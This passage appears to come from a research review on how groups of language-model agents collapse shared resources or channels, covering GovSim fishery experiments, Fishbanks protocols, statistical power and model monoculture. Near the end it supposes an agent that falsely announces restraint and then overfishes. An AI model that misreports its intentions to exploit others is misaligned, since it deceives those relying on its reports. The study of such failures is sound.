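Researchers can test whether agents could have avoided a failure by computing a planner's best joint policy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did this under the same rules that their agents faced. The planner's policy kept the store at or above the half-full level in every condition, including those in which the language models drained it, so survival was feasible. Failing to find such a policy would not have proved that survival was impossible, because the planner considered only policies that use the same fixed proportions in every round, and taking turns might succeed where those fail.

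The planner must also respect the viability limits. When electricity was scarce, one way the group could preserve the store was to switch off some of its demand. A policy that relied on such cuts would not count if a limit required every agent to run at full power. For tasks such as coding, a worked solution can replace the planner. Khatua and colleagues wrote a solution for each set of features that passes all the tests together. Sometimes arithmetic is enough to show whether collapse is avoidable. Rehm's five agents need a total of 35 units a round, and the lake can supply 50 in the easiest version but only 28 in the hardest. In the hardest version, a group without savings cannot avoid collapse unless it shrinks.

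Changing an agent's partners shows whether the problem comes from one combination of agents. An agent that dies in one group but survives in another is viable "in other company", as the definition requires. The test can also be reversed by moving a suspect agent into a healthy group. Piatti and colleagues let four agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. These groups had a survival rate of 33.3%, compared with 53.3% for groups without a newcomer.

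A longer run can reveal a late collapse or a slow recovery. An agent that reaches the end of a run may still be only what *Viability Space Decomposition* calls transiently viable. Researchers should also vary what the agents know about the end. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues hid the number of rounds, so their agents could not plan to empty the store in the last one. If depletion always comes just before a known end date, and moves when that date moves, the agents are harvesting because the game is about to end.

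In the last comparison, researchers restart the agents with empty memories but leave the resource as it was. If the restarted agents recover, something in the old agents' memories or habits was preventing recovery. If they fail too, the cause may be damage to the resource. In a game from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents empty a full stock if they all take the maximum in a single round, and an empty stock never refills, so no group could recover from it. Recovery after a restart does not rule out collapse, since a restart is outside help. Researchers have to leave the original agents running to find out whether they can recover unaided.

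These comparisons can show that interaction caused a collapse, but not which part of the interaction was responsible. To identify that part, *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the group, the messages its members can send and what they can see of each other's progress. In a trading game, agents based on Claude 4.6 Sonnet ended up richer when they could communicate less, so more communication does not always help.

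### A worked example

Suppose researchers follow one agent, chosen in advance, through 20 runs in each of three conditions. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Runs survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the whole resource | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Matched scarcity, partners that do not react | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| Together with live partners | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |

The agent's survival rate is 0.90 alone and 0.30 in company, a gap of 0.60. Scarcity accounts for 0.05 of that gap (0.90 − 0.85), and the partners' conduct accounts for the other 0.55 (0.85 − 0.30). If a planner also finds a policy that keeps everyone viable, and the agents never recover when the researchers extend the failed runs, then the failures are avoidable interaction collapse.

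"The partners' conduct" is shorthand, because the 0.55 covers the whole exchange, including the agent's own part in it. The agent may also behave differently with live partners, for instance by harvesting more because it expects them to do so. To see how much the agent contributed, the researchers could replace it with a simple program that always takes what it needs.

The split also holds only for this level of scarcity. With twice the resource, the same greedy partners might do no harm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly found that agents with the same instructions left the store healthy when it refilled quickly and drained it when it refilled more slowly. The condition with plenty of electricity also served as a check that the instructions alone did not make the agents drain the store.

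### What a few runs can show

With 20 runs per condition, the example's 0.55 drop in survival rate from live interaction has a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.73, so live interaction clearly does harm. The 0.05 drop from scarcity has an interval of about −0.17 to 0.27, which includes zero, so scarcity may have no effect. Reliably distinguishing survival rates of 0.90 and 0.85 would take nearly 700 runs per condition.

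Many experiments have far fewer runs. GovSim used five runs for each model in each scenario, and both Shen and colleagues and Rehm also ran each main condition five times per model. If the true survival rate is p, the chance that all five runs fail is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.45. Five failures in five runs are therefore compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 45% (a one-sided 95% bound). The bound falls to 26% after ten failures in ten runs and 14% after 20 in 20. By the same calculation, five survivals in five runs imply only that the true rate is about 55% or more.

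Counting agents instead of runs makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If five runs of five agents all end in extinction, treating the 25 deaths as independent would lower the bound from 45% to 11%. But the agents in a run share one resource and one history, and may all have died of the same cause. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an interacting population counts as one observation, however many agents it contains.

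Some common ways of computing uncertainty also fail when the runs all agree. Shen and colleagues use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the runs already observed. In one comparison between two sets of five runs, it gives a difference of 81.4 points with an interval from 80.8 to 82.2. The interval is narrow because the runs in each condition were so alike. A bootstrap cannot account for an outcome that has not yet occurred, so five failures out of five would give a survival rate of zero with no uncertainty. Greenwood's formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses for the intervals around survival curves, gives no usable interval once every run has failed. For small samples, researchers can use exact binomial bounds like the ones above, or the Wilson intervals in *CooperBench*.

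Chance can also produce a large gap between identical systems. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared two coordination tools on 100 customer-service tasks, before either tool had started doing anything. One set-up scored 18 percentage points higher than the other, but 3 points lower when they repeated the test with a different random seed. Those figures are for task success with one model on one benchmark, so the noise in survival rates may be larger or smaller. Anyone using the protocol can measure that noise by running the same condition twice.

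GovSim's newcomer result looks weaker given how few runs it is based on. With three scenarios and five runs of each, the drop in survival from 53.3% to 33.3% means that five of 15 runs survived instead of eight. If the newcomer had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance almost half the time.

### Telling collapse from similar failures

The table sets out the typical results for each kind of failure.

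| What happened | Alone | Same share, partners that do not react | Together | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable interaction collapse | survives | survives | fails and cannot return | a planner finds a policy that keeps everyone viable |
| Ordinary coordination failure | survives | survives | survives with a poor result | the agents can still improve without help |
| Plain scarcity | may survive on the whole resource | fails | fails | no joint policy can meet everyone's needs |
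| Decay of a single agent | fails over time | fails over time | fails over time | the survival curves alone and in company are alike |
| Deliberate stopping | may stop | may stop | stops while able to go on | the log records a choice, and no limit was broken |
| Harvesting at a known end | may empty the stock at the end | may empty the stock at the end | viable until the last rounds | the depletion moves when the end date moves |

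Some failures caused by plain scarcity are also cases of unavoidable collapse. Such a failure counts as interaction collapse only if each agent could have survived with the whole resource to itself. In that case, the remedy is a larger resource or a smaller group.

Slow recovery is harder to classify. Suppose a stock that doubles every round has fallen to 1 unit, and the agents can live on savings for a while. If they all stop harvesting, the stock returns to 20 in five rounds, so researchers who watch for only three would wrongly report a collapse. A sensible rule is to fix the waiting period before the run and make it at least as long as the planner's best policy would need to restore the group. If the agents' savings last only two rounds, the collapse is real even though the resource recovers, because the savings run out before the stock returns.

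*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents with a fixed pool of credits for an outside service. The organisation refills the pool every day, so if the agents use it up by noon, they can do nothing until the next morning. This is an ordinary coordination failure because the agents recover without outside help. The daily refill was part of the set-up from the start, like the regrowth of fish. It would be a collapse if the agents had to answer every request within an hour or lose the job for good, because the refill would come too late.

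Deadlock can be either ordinary coordination failure or collapse. In *Theory of Scene*, two identical agents that could not communicate had to collect coloured balls, and whenever both chose the same ball, neither got it. With randomness switched off, they kept choosing the same ball and never finished the task. Nothing had been used up, and a different choice at the next step would have worked, which suggests ordinary coordination failure. But each agent could have collected balls alone, and two agents that always reason alike may never choose differently. If the researchers had set a minimum rate in advance, such as one ball every ten steps, a permanent deadlock would count as a collapse of function.

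Harm can also fall on outsiders while the agents do well. A group of trading agents might stay profitable for years by draining a reservoir that a nearby town depends on. This isn't interaction collapse, because every agent in the group can still do its job, though the harm may be worse than in many collapses. If an agent runs the town's water supply and draws on the reservoir, it is part of the interaction, and its failure counts. Researchers therefore need to list the viability limits and the agents whose survival they will track before the run begins.

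## Depletion of a shared resource

Agents can cause one another to fail without exchanging messages, by using up a resource they share. Economists call this a common-pool resource, meaning that anyone can take from it and whatever one agent takes is gone for the rest. Fisheries are the standard example, but a shared budget for an outside service works in much the same way.

Agents may overharvest because their incentives reward taking too much, even when they understand the situation perfectly. They may also misjudge what their catch will do to the stock, and so fail by their own standards. Or they may communicate poorly, so that each agent would hold back if it knew the others were about to, but none of them can tell. Most of the experiments on language-model agents point to poor reasoning or poor communication, even though depletion looks like a problem of incentives.

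### When taking more pays

In the GovSim fishery, the five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave in the lake double to its full capacity of 100 tons.

Suppose one agent takes 20 while the others still take 10. They leave 40, and the next month starts with 80. If the group then holds the stock at 80, it can take 40 a month, or 8 each. The agent that took 20 gains 10 in the first month and loses 2 in every later month.

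The same calculation works for any number of agents n and any extra catch x. The group leaves 50 − x, which doubles to 100 − 2x. Holding the stock there allows a total catch of 50 − x a month, so each agent's share is x/n smaller than before. With r rounds still to come, the agent's net gain is:

x − r × (x/n) = x × (1 − r/n)

This is positive when r is less than n, so an agent gains from taking extra when fewer rounds remain than there are agents, whatever the size of the extra catch. In a 12-month run with five agents, an agent that takes 10 extra in the first month gains 10 but loses 22 over the following months. If it takes the 10 extra in month 8 instead, it loses only 8. A lone owner of the lake would lose x in every later month, and so could gain only by taking extra in the last one. With five agents, the group still loses x a month, but the agent that caused the loss bears a fifth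 of it.

If all five agents take 20 tons each in the first month, they empty the lake. Each ends the year with 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught.

The calculation assumes that the other agents each take 10 tons in the month of the extra catch, that the group then settles at the new level and shares equally, and that an agent values later fish as much as present ones. The second assumption matters most, because if the group instead rebuilds the stock and still shares the catch equally, overharvesting leaves the overharvester better off however many months remain. From 80 tons the group must leave 50, so it can take only 30, or 6 each, and the lake is full again a month later. The overharvester has then gained 10 tons and lost 4.

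A group can remove the profit from overfishing by making the offender repay. After an extra catch of 5, the lake starts the next month at 90. If the other four agents take their usual 10 each and the offender takes nothing, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the offender has gained 5 and lost 10. But the shortfall doubles when the fish reproduce, so repayment by the offender alone works only for small offences. After an extra catch of 10, the lake starts at 80, the others take 40, and the remaining 40 double to 80 again. Even if the offender never fishes again, the stock stays at 80 unless the other agents also cut back. The group also needs a way to enforce repayment, such as the binding rules that agents can pass in Rehm's self-governing version of the fishery.

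Agents' expectations of each other also matter. When requests exceed the stock, GovSim hands out the fish one unit at a time, at random, until it has met each request or the lake is empty. If the other four agents ask for everything, an agent that asks for only 10 saves no fish and gets less. Everyone asking for everything is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

A known end date gives agents more reason to overfish. If everybody expects the group to empty the lake next month, a fish left in the water now becomes two fish next month, which split among five agents gives each an expected two-fifths of a fish. An agent does better to take the fish now, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier month, back to the first, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GovSim avoids this by instructing each agent to maximise its income over many months without saying when the run will end.

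### Whether rational agents must deplete the stock

Rational agents do not always destroy a shared resource, as Kirk (2025) shows in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*. In Kirk's model, one party extracts value from a relationship, and the other cannot leave but chooses how much effort to put in. Too much extraction can push the relationship into failure, which is an absorbing state (one that the system cannot leave).

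Kirk proves that every equilibrium of a standard type, in which each party's action depends only on the current state, keeps the relationship alive under three main conditions:

- in every viable state, the extracting party has a safe action that is certain to keep the relationship viable;
- every unsafe action carries at least some minimum probability of failure, p*;
- the loss from failure, M, is large enough.

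The proof rests on comparing a safe action with an unsafe one. If each period's payoff lies between −u and u, an unsafe action is worth at most u − M × p* and a safe one at least −u, so the safe action is better once M exceeds 2u/p*. Without the minimum risk p*, the party could choose actions with ever smaller chances of failure, and no fixed loss would deter all of them. Kirk adds that patience makes paths to failure less attractive, because what the party stands to lose lies in the future.

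The fishery example gives a rough estimate of how patient an agent must be for holding back to be worthwhile. Suppose each month is followed by another with probability d, so an agent can expect d/(1 − d) later months. If the other four agents take 10 each, an agent that asks for the whole lake gets 60, which is 50 more than usual, but nothing in any later month. Since it loses 10 in each later month, asking for the whole lake yields more only if the agent expects fewer than five of them, the same five-round threshold as before. This corresponds to d below 5/6, or about 0.83. An agent with a higher d does better by holding back.

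The lower the risk of destroying the stock, the more patient an agent must be for restraint to be worthwhile. If an extra catch of 10 destroys the stock with probability p and otherwise does no harm, restraint is worthwhile when d is at least 0.5 for p = 1, and at least 0.91 for p = 0.1.

So rational agents need not deplete the stock, but Kirk's theorem doesn't guarantee that five fishers will preserve it, because it assumes a single extracting party and a large loss from failure. Kirk points out that ordinary equilibria can still lead to collapse when the short-run gain is large enough. With five fishers, no single agent has a safe action, because the other four can empty the lake whatever it does. If the agents are patient, shared restraint is an equilibrium, but so is everyone taking as much as they can, and we can't tell from theory alone which one a group of language models will reach.

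### The original GovSim experiments

Piatti and colleagues ran the first GovSim experiments with models that were current in early 2024, so their figures are now dated. Each month the five agents privately chose their catches, learned what everyone had taken, and then discussed it in a group chat. All five ran on the same model, with instructions worded to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation.

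The experiments used the same arithmetic for the fishery and two other scenarios: a pasture, where each flock of sheep eats a hectare of grass, and a river, where each pallet of widgets a factory makes pollutes 1% of the water. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 months, out of five runs in each scenario. Models not in the table scored zero in all three scenarios.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Overall |
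|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

Many of the weaker models emptied the resource in the first month in every run. A desire for profit can't easily explain this, because an agent that empties the lake in month 1, while the others take 10 each, gains 50 that month but gives up 110 over the rest of the year.

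The differences between stories are even more telling. GPT-4-turbo saved the fishery in all five runs and lost the pasture in all five, although the payoffs were identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has only one quantity to track, whereas the pasture has both sheep and grass. That would be a failure of reasoning. (The models ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers. Five runs of one story may therefore be close copies of each other, and a different wording of the pasture might have produced a different score.)

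Tests of individual skills support the same conclusion. When asked in isolation how much to harvest, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Their accuracy on that question accounted for 92% of the variation in how long their groups survived. But this is a correlation across a small set of models, and the models that scored higher were probably more capable overall.

In another test, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody did that?" Groups lasted four months longer on average. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral went from surviving in none of their five runs to surviving in all five. The payoffs had not changed, so incentives alone did not cause the earlier collapses.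 But the added sentence both did the agents' arithmetic for them and gave all five the same number to settle on, and a conversation might also have given them a shared number.

For the four models with a survival rate above 10%, overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not talk. When they could talk, more than half of their messages were negotiation, usually about a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. Only about 1% were excuses or punishment, so these groups had very little means of holding an agent to what it had agreed.

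Together, the original experiments point to bad reasoning as the main cause of depletion, with poor communication as a second cause. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced most of the results, including the advantage of larger models.

### Identical agents and the single bad round

*Theory of Scene* starts from a different weakness, which it calls the symmetry trap. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, so they collide when a task requires them to split up. This happened to the two agents that kept reaching for the same coloured ball. Efforts to make agents behave differently then cause them to split up when they need to act together.

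Choosing at random can make collisions less frequent, but it cannot rule them out. Suppose two agents each pick one of K targets, independently but with the same probabilities p₁ to p_K. They collide with probability p₁² + … + p_K², which is at least 1/K. With eight balls, the chance of a collision is therefore at least 1/8. To clear the table in four steps, the minimum, the agents must avoid colliding with eight, six, four and two balls left. The chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%.

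Asking each agent to predict the other didn't solve the problem either. When the agents had to split up, the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. The paper's remedy is to instruct each agent to work out from the scene whether the group should converge or divide the work, and then take the part that matches its label. Labels such as "Leader" and "Follower" didn't help without that reasoning. When agents were told to reason this way but had no labels, with identical descriptions and randomness switched off, they finished 0.7% of the tasks that required them to split up, compared with 100% once they had labels.

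The paper then applies these instructions to GovSim, with no discussion between agents and no universalization hint. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with extended thinking off. "Survival" here means the share of the 12 rounds that the stock lasted, averaged over 50 games, so these numbers can't be compared with Piatti and colleagues' survival rates.

| Instructions | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
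|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Predict the others, then respond | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

The opening requests in the pasture game show two errors. Agents told to take the most useful action often asked for half the stock, because the other half would grow back to the full amount. That is correct for a lone harvester but five times too much for one of five. Agents told to predict what the others would do expected heavy harvesting and tried to harvest before them. Rushing to harvest is a sensible response to that expectation, but it helps bring about the heavy harvesting they expected. With one method of prediction, the agents emptied the river in the first round of all 50 pollution games.

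Five identical agents can fish sustainably if each takes 10 tons, so the symmetry trap isn't what ruins a five-agent fishery. The trap would matter in a much larger group. With 100 agents and the same lake, the sustainable share is half a ton each, but GovSim accepts only whole numbers. Half of the agents would have to take one ton and the other half nothing, which identical agents cannot easily arrange.

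Sameness also does damage by making all the agents go wrong together. In the paper's extended games of 120 rounds, half of the pasture runs had ended by round 12 and half of the pollution runs by round 28. The agents took almost exactly the sustainable half of the stock each round, then took nearly all of it in a single round. They divided by the number of agents as usual, but in that round they divided the whole stock instead of the half they could safely take.

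A single agent making this mistake would take 20 instead of 10, and the stock would fall only to 80. The stock empties in one round only if nearly all five agents make the mistake together. If half the pasture runs end within 12 rounds, the chance of this happening in any given round is about 5.6%. If the agents erred independently, each would have to err more than half the time for all five to do so together that often, which contradicts their good record in other rounds. The errors must therefore be linked, presumably because all five agents run the same model on the same scene.

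Even a rare error is fatal if the run is long enough and the damage is permanent. If the chance of a fatal round is e, the chance of surviving T rounds is (1 − e)ᵀ. The pollution runs imply an e of about 2.4%. Constant rates of 5.6% and 2.4% would give average survival of about 74% and 88% in 12-round games. These are close to the 72.0% and 84.5% in the table, so a constant risk per round describes the results reasonably well. To have a 90% chance of lasting 120 rounds, a group would need the chance of a fatal round to be below about 1 in 1,100. An operator who watched ten good rounds would learn very little about whether a group met that standard.

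The fishery runs ended differently, in that the agents emptied the lake just before a known last round. With no later rounds to save fish for, an extra catch harms no agent, so this counts as collapse only if the researchers had required a living stock at the end. The agents also showed far more restraint than backward induction from a known end date would predict, since purely selfish agents that expected the same of each other would have emptied the lake in round 1.

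The paper's comparison is evidence that the agents reasoned badly, because the payoffs, the model and the lack of communication between agents were the same throughout. However, the instructions tell agents to settle on a division and take only their own share. This helps them with the arithmetic but also gives them a norm of fairness, and some of the improvement may come from the norm.

### Telling agents how they stand with one another

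If grabbing is a sensible response to agents that grab, whether a shared resource lasts may depend on what the agents believe about each other. Shen and colleagues varied those beliefs by adding statements to each agent's instructions. The statements described how favourably the agent regards the others (attitude), how far it believes them (trust), or how readily it follows their suggestions (influence), and each was positive, negative or neutral. Every agent could see all the statements, including those about other agents. Groups of three or five then played the GovSim fishery, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B.

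Friendly groups usually did better than hostile ones. For each model and type of relation, the study compared groups of three whose relations were all positive with groups of three whose relations were all negative. The positive groups had clearly higher composite scores in ten of the 12 comparisons. The other two, both with Qwen, were inconclusive.

Telling agents to like each other did not help consistently, so it does not follow that developers should do it. Compared with groups that received no statement, GPT-4.1 barely changed in groups of five, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen gained in some arrangements and lost in others. Llama gained 41.0 points from positive influence when the statements linked the agents in a chain, but 0.3 points when they linked them in a tree. The agents could send the same messages in both cases.

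The most revealing result is that telling agents their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with saying nothing. A hostile relation might give an agent some reason to expect overharvesting, but a neutral one gives it hardly any. The fish, the payoffs and the rules for discussion had not changed, so the study provides little evidence about bad incentives or a poor channel of communication. It shows that the agents' reasoning shifts with the framing, although the positive and negative statements may also have worked by changing what agents expected of one another.

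Shen and colleagues also describe a first month, before the agents had any shared history, in which a group with mixed attitudes overharvested while a friendly group split the sustainable catch equally. GovSim's agents harvest before they talk, so conversation can't have caused that difference, though it may well have amplified differences later.

### Two ways of communicating in Fishbanks

The best evidence that poor communication is a cause of collapse comes from Fishbanks, a game that MIT's John Sterman has long run with human teams. Companies share an ocean and decide each round how many boats to send out. More boats bring in more fish, but the stock recovers slowly. In the MIT Media Lab article *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, Chopra (2026) describes a version with six identical AI agents, all told to maximise their catch over 35 rounds.

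In one condition the agents told each other their decisions and their reasons. Chopra calls this style A2A, after Google's protocol for messages between agents. In the other they used the Ripple Effect Protocol (REP), which has no central controller. With REP, each agent also says how its decision would change if circumstances changed, for example that it could keep its fleet small if others did the same. Software running beside each agent combines these statements from its neighbours into a few shared quantities, such as a sustainable quota, which the agent takes into account in its next decision.

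Both groups crashed the stock in the first few rounds, from about 2,500 fish to fewer than 200. What differed was the aftermath.

| | A2A | REP |
|---|---|---|
| Fish caught | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |
| Fish left at the end | 29 | 701 |

With A2A, most agents eventually cut back, but at different times, so whenever the stock began to recover, at least one was still fishing heavily. With REP, they cut back at about the same time and the stock recovered. They later overfished again, and the stock recovered once more after they cut back.

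Total catch understates the difference between the protocols. If fishing alone caused the early crash, each group caught at least 2,300 fish before the protocols had any effect. That leaves at most about 1,150 for the A2A group in the remaining rounds, against nearly 2,200 for the REP group. The REP group's profit was 74% higher on a catch only 30% larger, presumably because boats cost money to run even when there is little to catch.

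Since the agents and their goals were the same, the failure to recover seems to come from poorly timed communication. The early crash has a different cause, because REP did not prevent it. Chopra attributes it to greedy agents facing delayed feedback, which is a mixture of bad incentives and bad reasoning.

Neither group clearly suffered interaction collapse. The REP group recovered without outside help, so its crash doesn't qualify, even though it destroyed more than 90% of the stock. The A2A group had not recovered by the end, but its stock was not extinct, and a joint pause in fishing might have revived it. The article sets no minimum catch or profit that a company needed to stay in business.

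There are good reasons to wait for an independent test. Chopra is the first author of the paper that introduced REP, the favoured protocol, which he developed with colleagues at MIT, Project Iceberg and Cisco. The article doesn't include the number of runs per condition, and a single lucky recovery could account for much of the gap. Besides improving timing, REP adds an explicit quota to the agents' deliberations, and it adds computation when a language model combines their statements. A fairer comparison would give A2A agents the same quota and amount of computation.

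An earlier test gave a weaker result. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol* (REP), ran Fishbanks five times with 12 agents based on Claude 3 Haiku. Over eight seasons, communicating through REP rather than A2A kept the stock above a critical level for two more seasons, but the stock still ran down in both conditions.

The protocol also relies on agents cooperating and reporting truthfully, and Chopra and colleagues leave agents that misreport to future work. An agent could announce that it will hold back if the others do, wait for them to bring in their boats, and then send out its own. The fishery calculation gives it a reason to do this when few rounds remain.

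## Congestion and conflict in a shared system

Agents can make a shared resource useless to one another by all using it at once, even when heavy use does it no lasting harm. A radio channel, a job queue or a service that accepts a fixed number of requests a minute recovers moments after heavy use, whereas a fish stock needs time to regrow after a heavy catch.

### A channel for ten agents

Ten agents share a radio channel. Time runs in short slots, and a slot carries a message only if exactly one agent transmits in it. When two or more transmit, the messages collide and none gets through. Each agent always has something to send and decides at random, slot by slot, whether to transmit. Phan, Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks*, give the chance that agent i gets a message through as:

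success of agent i = pᵢ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) over all the other agents

Here p is the probability that an agent transmits in a given slot. If all ten agents use p = 0.1, each succeeds in 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9%, of the slots, and the channel carries a message in 38.7% of them. This is the highest rate possible when all agents use the same probability, but agents that could agree to take turns would fill every slot.

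Now some of the agents raise their probability to 0.5.

| Agents at 0.5 | Success of each agent at 0.5 | Success of each agent at 0.1 | Channel as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.9% | 38.7% |
| One | 19.4% | 2.2% | 38.7% |
| Four | 3.3% | 0.4% | 15.5% |
| All ten | 0.1% | | 1.0% |

If one agent raises its probability of sending in each slot from 0.1 to 0.5, it gets through five times as often. The other nine together lose as much as it gains, so an operator who watches only the channel's total would not notice the change. Once four agents have moved to 0.5, each of them does worse than when all ten stayed at 0.1. None of the four can fix this alone, because an agent that goes back to 0.1 while the other three stay at 0.5 gets through in only 0.7% of slots.

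An agent always gains by transmitting more, as long as no other agent transmits in every slot. *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (2008) proves that the agents are at a Nash equilibrium if and only if at least one of them transmits in every slot. If two do, no agent gets anything through, which the paper calls network collapse. The agents could still recover fully in the next slot by all returning to a transmission probability of 0.1, so this is not yet interaction collapse in the sense used here.

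The agents lack a reason to return. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (2012) considers charging agents for transmitting, or installing a device that interferes with agents that transmit too much. Both methods need somebody in charge. Phan and colleagues avoid this by having each agent observe the channel for a while and test statistically whether the others are keeping to the agreed transmission probability. If the test indicates that they aren't, the agent transmits constantly for a fixed period.

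How quickly agents can detect a change in another agent's behavior depends on what they observe. When one agent raises its transmission probability to 0.5, the share of slots in which nobody transmits falls from 35% to 19%. An agent that tracks these empty slots needs about 70 slots to notice the change, while one that counts only its own successes needs more than 800. Both figures assume a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. False alarms are harmful because the punishment jams the channel.

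### Congestion that outlasts its cause

Software usually responds to a failed request by sending it again, and this can keep congestion going. The standard example in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) is the retry storm. A server slows down for a moment, so its clients give up waiting and repeat their requests. The server now has to handle the repeats as well as the originals, which slows it further and leads to more repeats. Its queues stay full and it does almost no useful work long after the original slowdown has passed. Engineers call a failure metastable if it persists in this way after its trigger has gone.

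*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models a server that absorbs one surge but gets stuck after another, so a group of agents that gets through one busy hour may still fail in the next. The effects can also last far longer than the original fault. In Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025, the initial database errors lasted from 11:48 pm to 2:40 am, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, stayed down for another 12 hours.

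A fair test of recovery from congestion therefore ends the surge, leaves the agents running under the same rules, and counts finished work rather than traffic. The earlier experiment with 200 extra sessions on a language-model server did this with synthetic traffic, but none of the experiments with live agents described below did.

### Why copies of one model make the same move

When ten agents share a channel, one greedy agent is a nuisance to the others, but ten would ruin it for everyone. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether the agents become greedy together, which is likely if they are built on the same model and have similar instructions and a similar view of events.

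Similar agents can do harm by adopting the same greedy rule, as when all ten move to 0.5. They can also do harm under a modest rule, if their individual choices coincide. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for how much demand then swings from round to round:

variance of demand = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

N is the number of agents, p is the probability that an agent asks for the resource, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With N = 10 and ρ = 0.25, the variance of demand is 3.25 times as large as with independent agents, although average demand is the same. If ρ = 1 and p = 0.1, all ten agents transmit in the same tenth of the slots and are silent in the rest, so no message gets through. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves more generally that identical agents with identical observations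 need a source of randomness to reach the best joint result in a game that requires them to act differently.

Copies of one language model end up remarkably alike, even though they choose their words partly at random. In an early version of a test in which agents built a game together, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, all based on one model. Eighteen of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of all possible pairs of agents therefore chose the same name, though they had nothing to gain from matching.

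Copies of a model can also give the same answer when they would gain from differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When two copies of a model were rewarded for giving different answers, they gave the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. When they were rewarded for matching, the copies matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. The similarity that jams a channel would therefore help agents that had to find the same meeting place.

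The models often understood the task and reasoned that they should pick something obscure, but this helps little if a copy reasons its way to the same answer. Telling them that they faced an identical copy made hardly any difference. They did better when they listed many valid answers and chose one at random, and also at a higher temperature, which makes their output more random. But even at extreme temperatures, people were better at choosing different answers from one another.

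Some newer models do well with a single partner. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play one-shot games without communication. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the Nash benchmark in nearly every type of game, while several small open models came close to the worst possible result in games where the two copies had to choose differently. The study left the frontier models out of its games with four to six agents because of cost, so it remains unclear whether they would do as well in larger groups.

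A small experiment suggests that a larger model may lose its advantage over a smaller one when many copies of it compete. In the minority game, each player picks one of two sides in every round, and the players on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, mixed copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro with copies of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in groups of 11. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents, but when there were six Pro agents, they scored 0.33 points less. Six agents are a majority of the group, so they lose whenever they all choose the same side, and this happens more often the more reliably they follow a shared rule.

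Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number to use as it liked. Few choices followed the number, and the Pro agents' advantage did not return. Their analysis shows that a fixed amount of randomness wouldn't have been enough anyway, because the amount needed rises with the number of copies. This was a pilot, and the result with six Pro agents comes from two runs.

Mixing models from different developers is the obvious remedy, and different models did agree less often in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. But they may still be too similar. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how far their trades moved together, apart from the response that the gap between price and value would explain. The more capable a pair of models was, the more alike they traded, and sharing a developer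 made no significant difference. (Seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, so this evidence is thinner than its significance levels suggest.)

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which copies of a single Claude or Gemini model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The models kept prices close to true value as long as the text they all read was accurate or merely vague. When they all read commentary claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors in a market made up entirely of these models rose to five to seven times the baseline.

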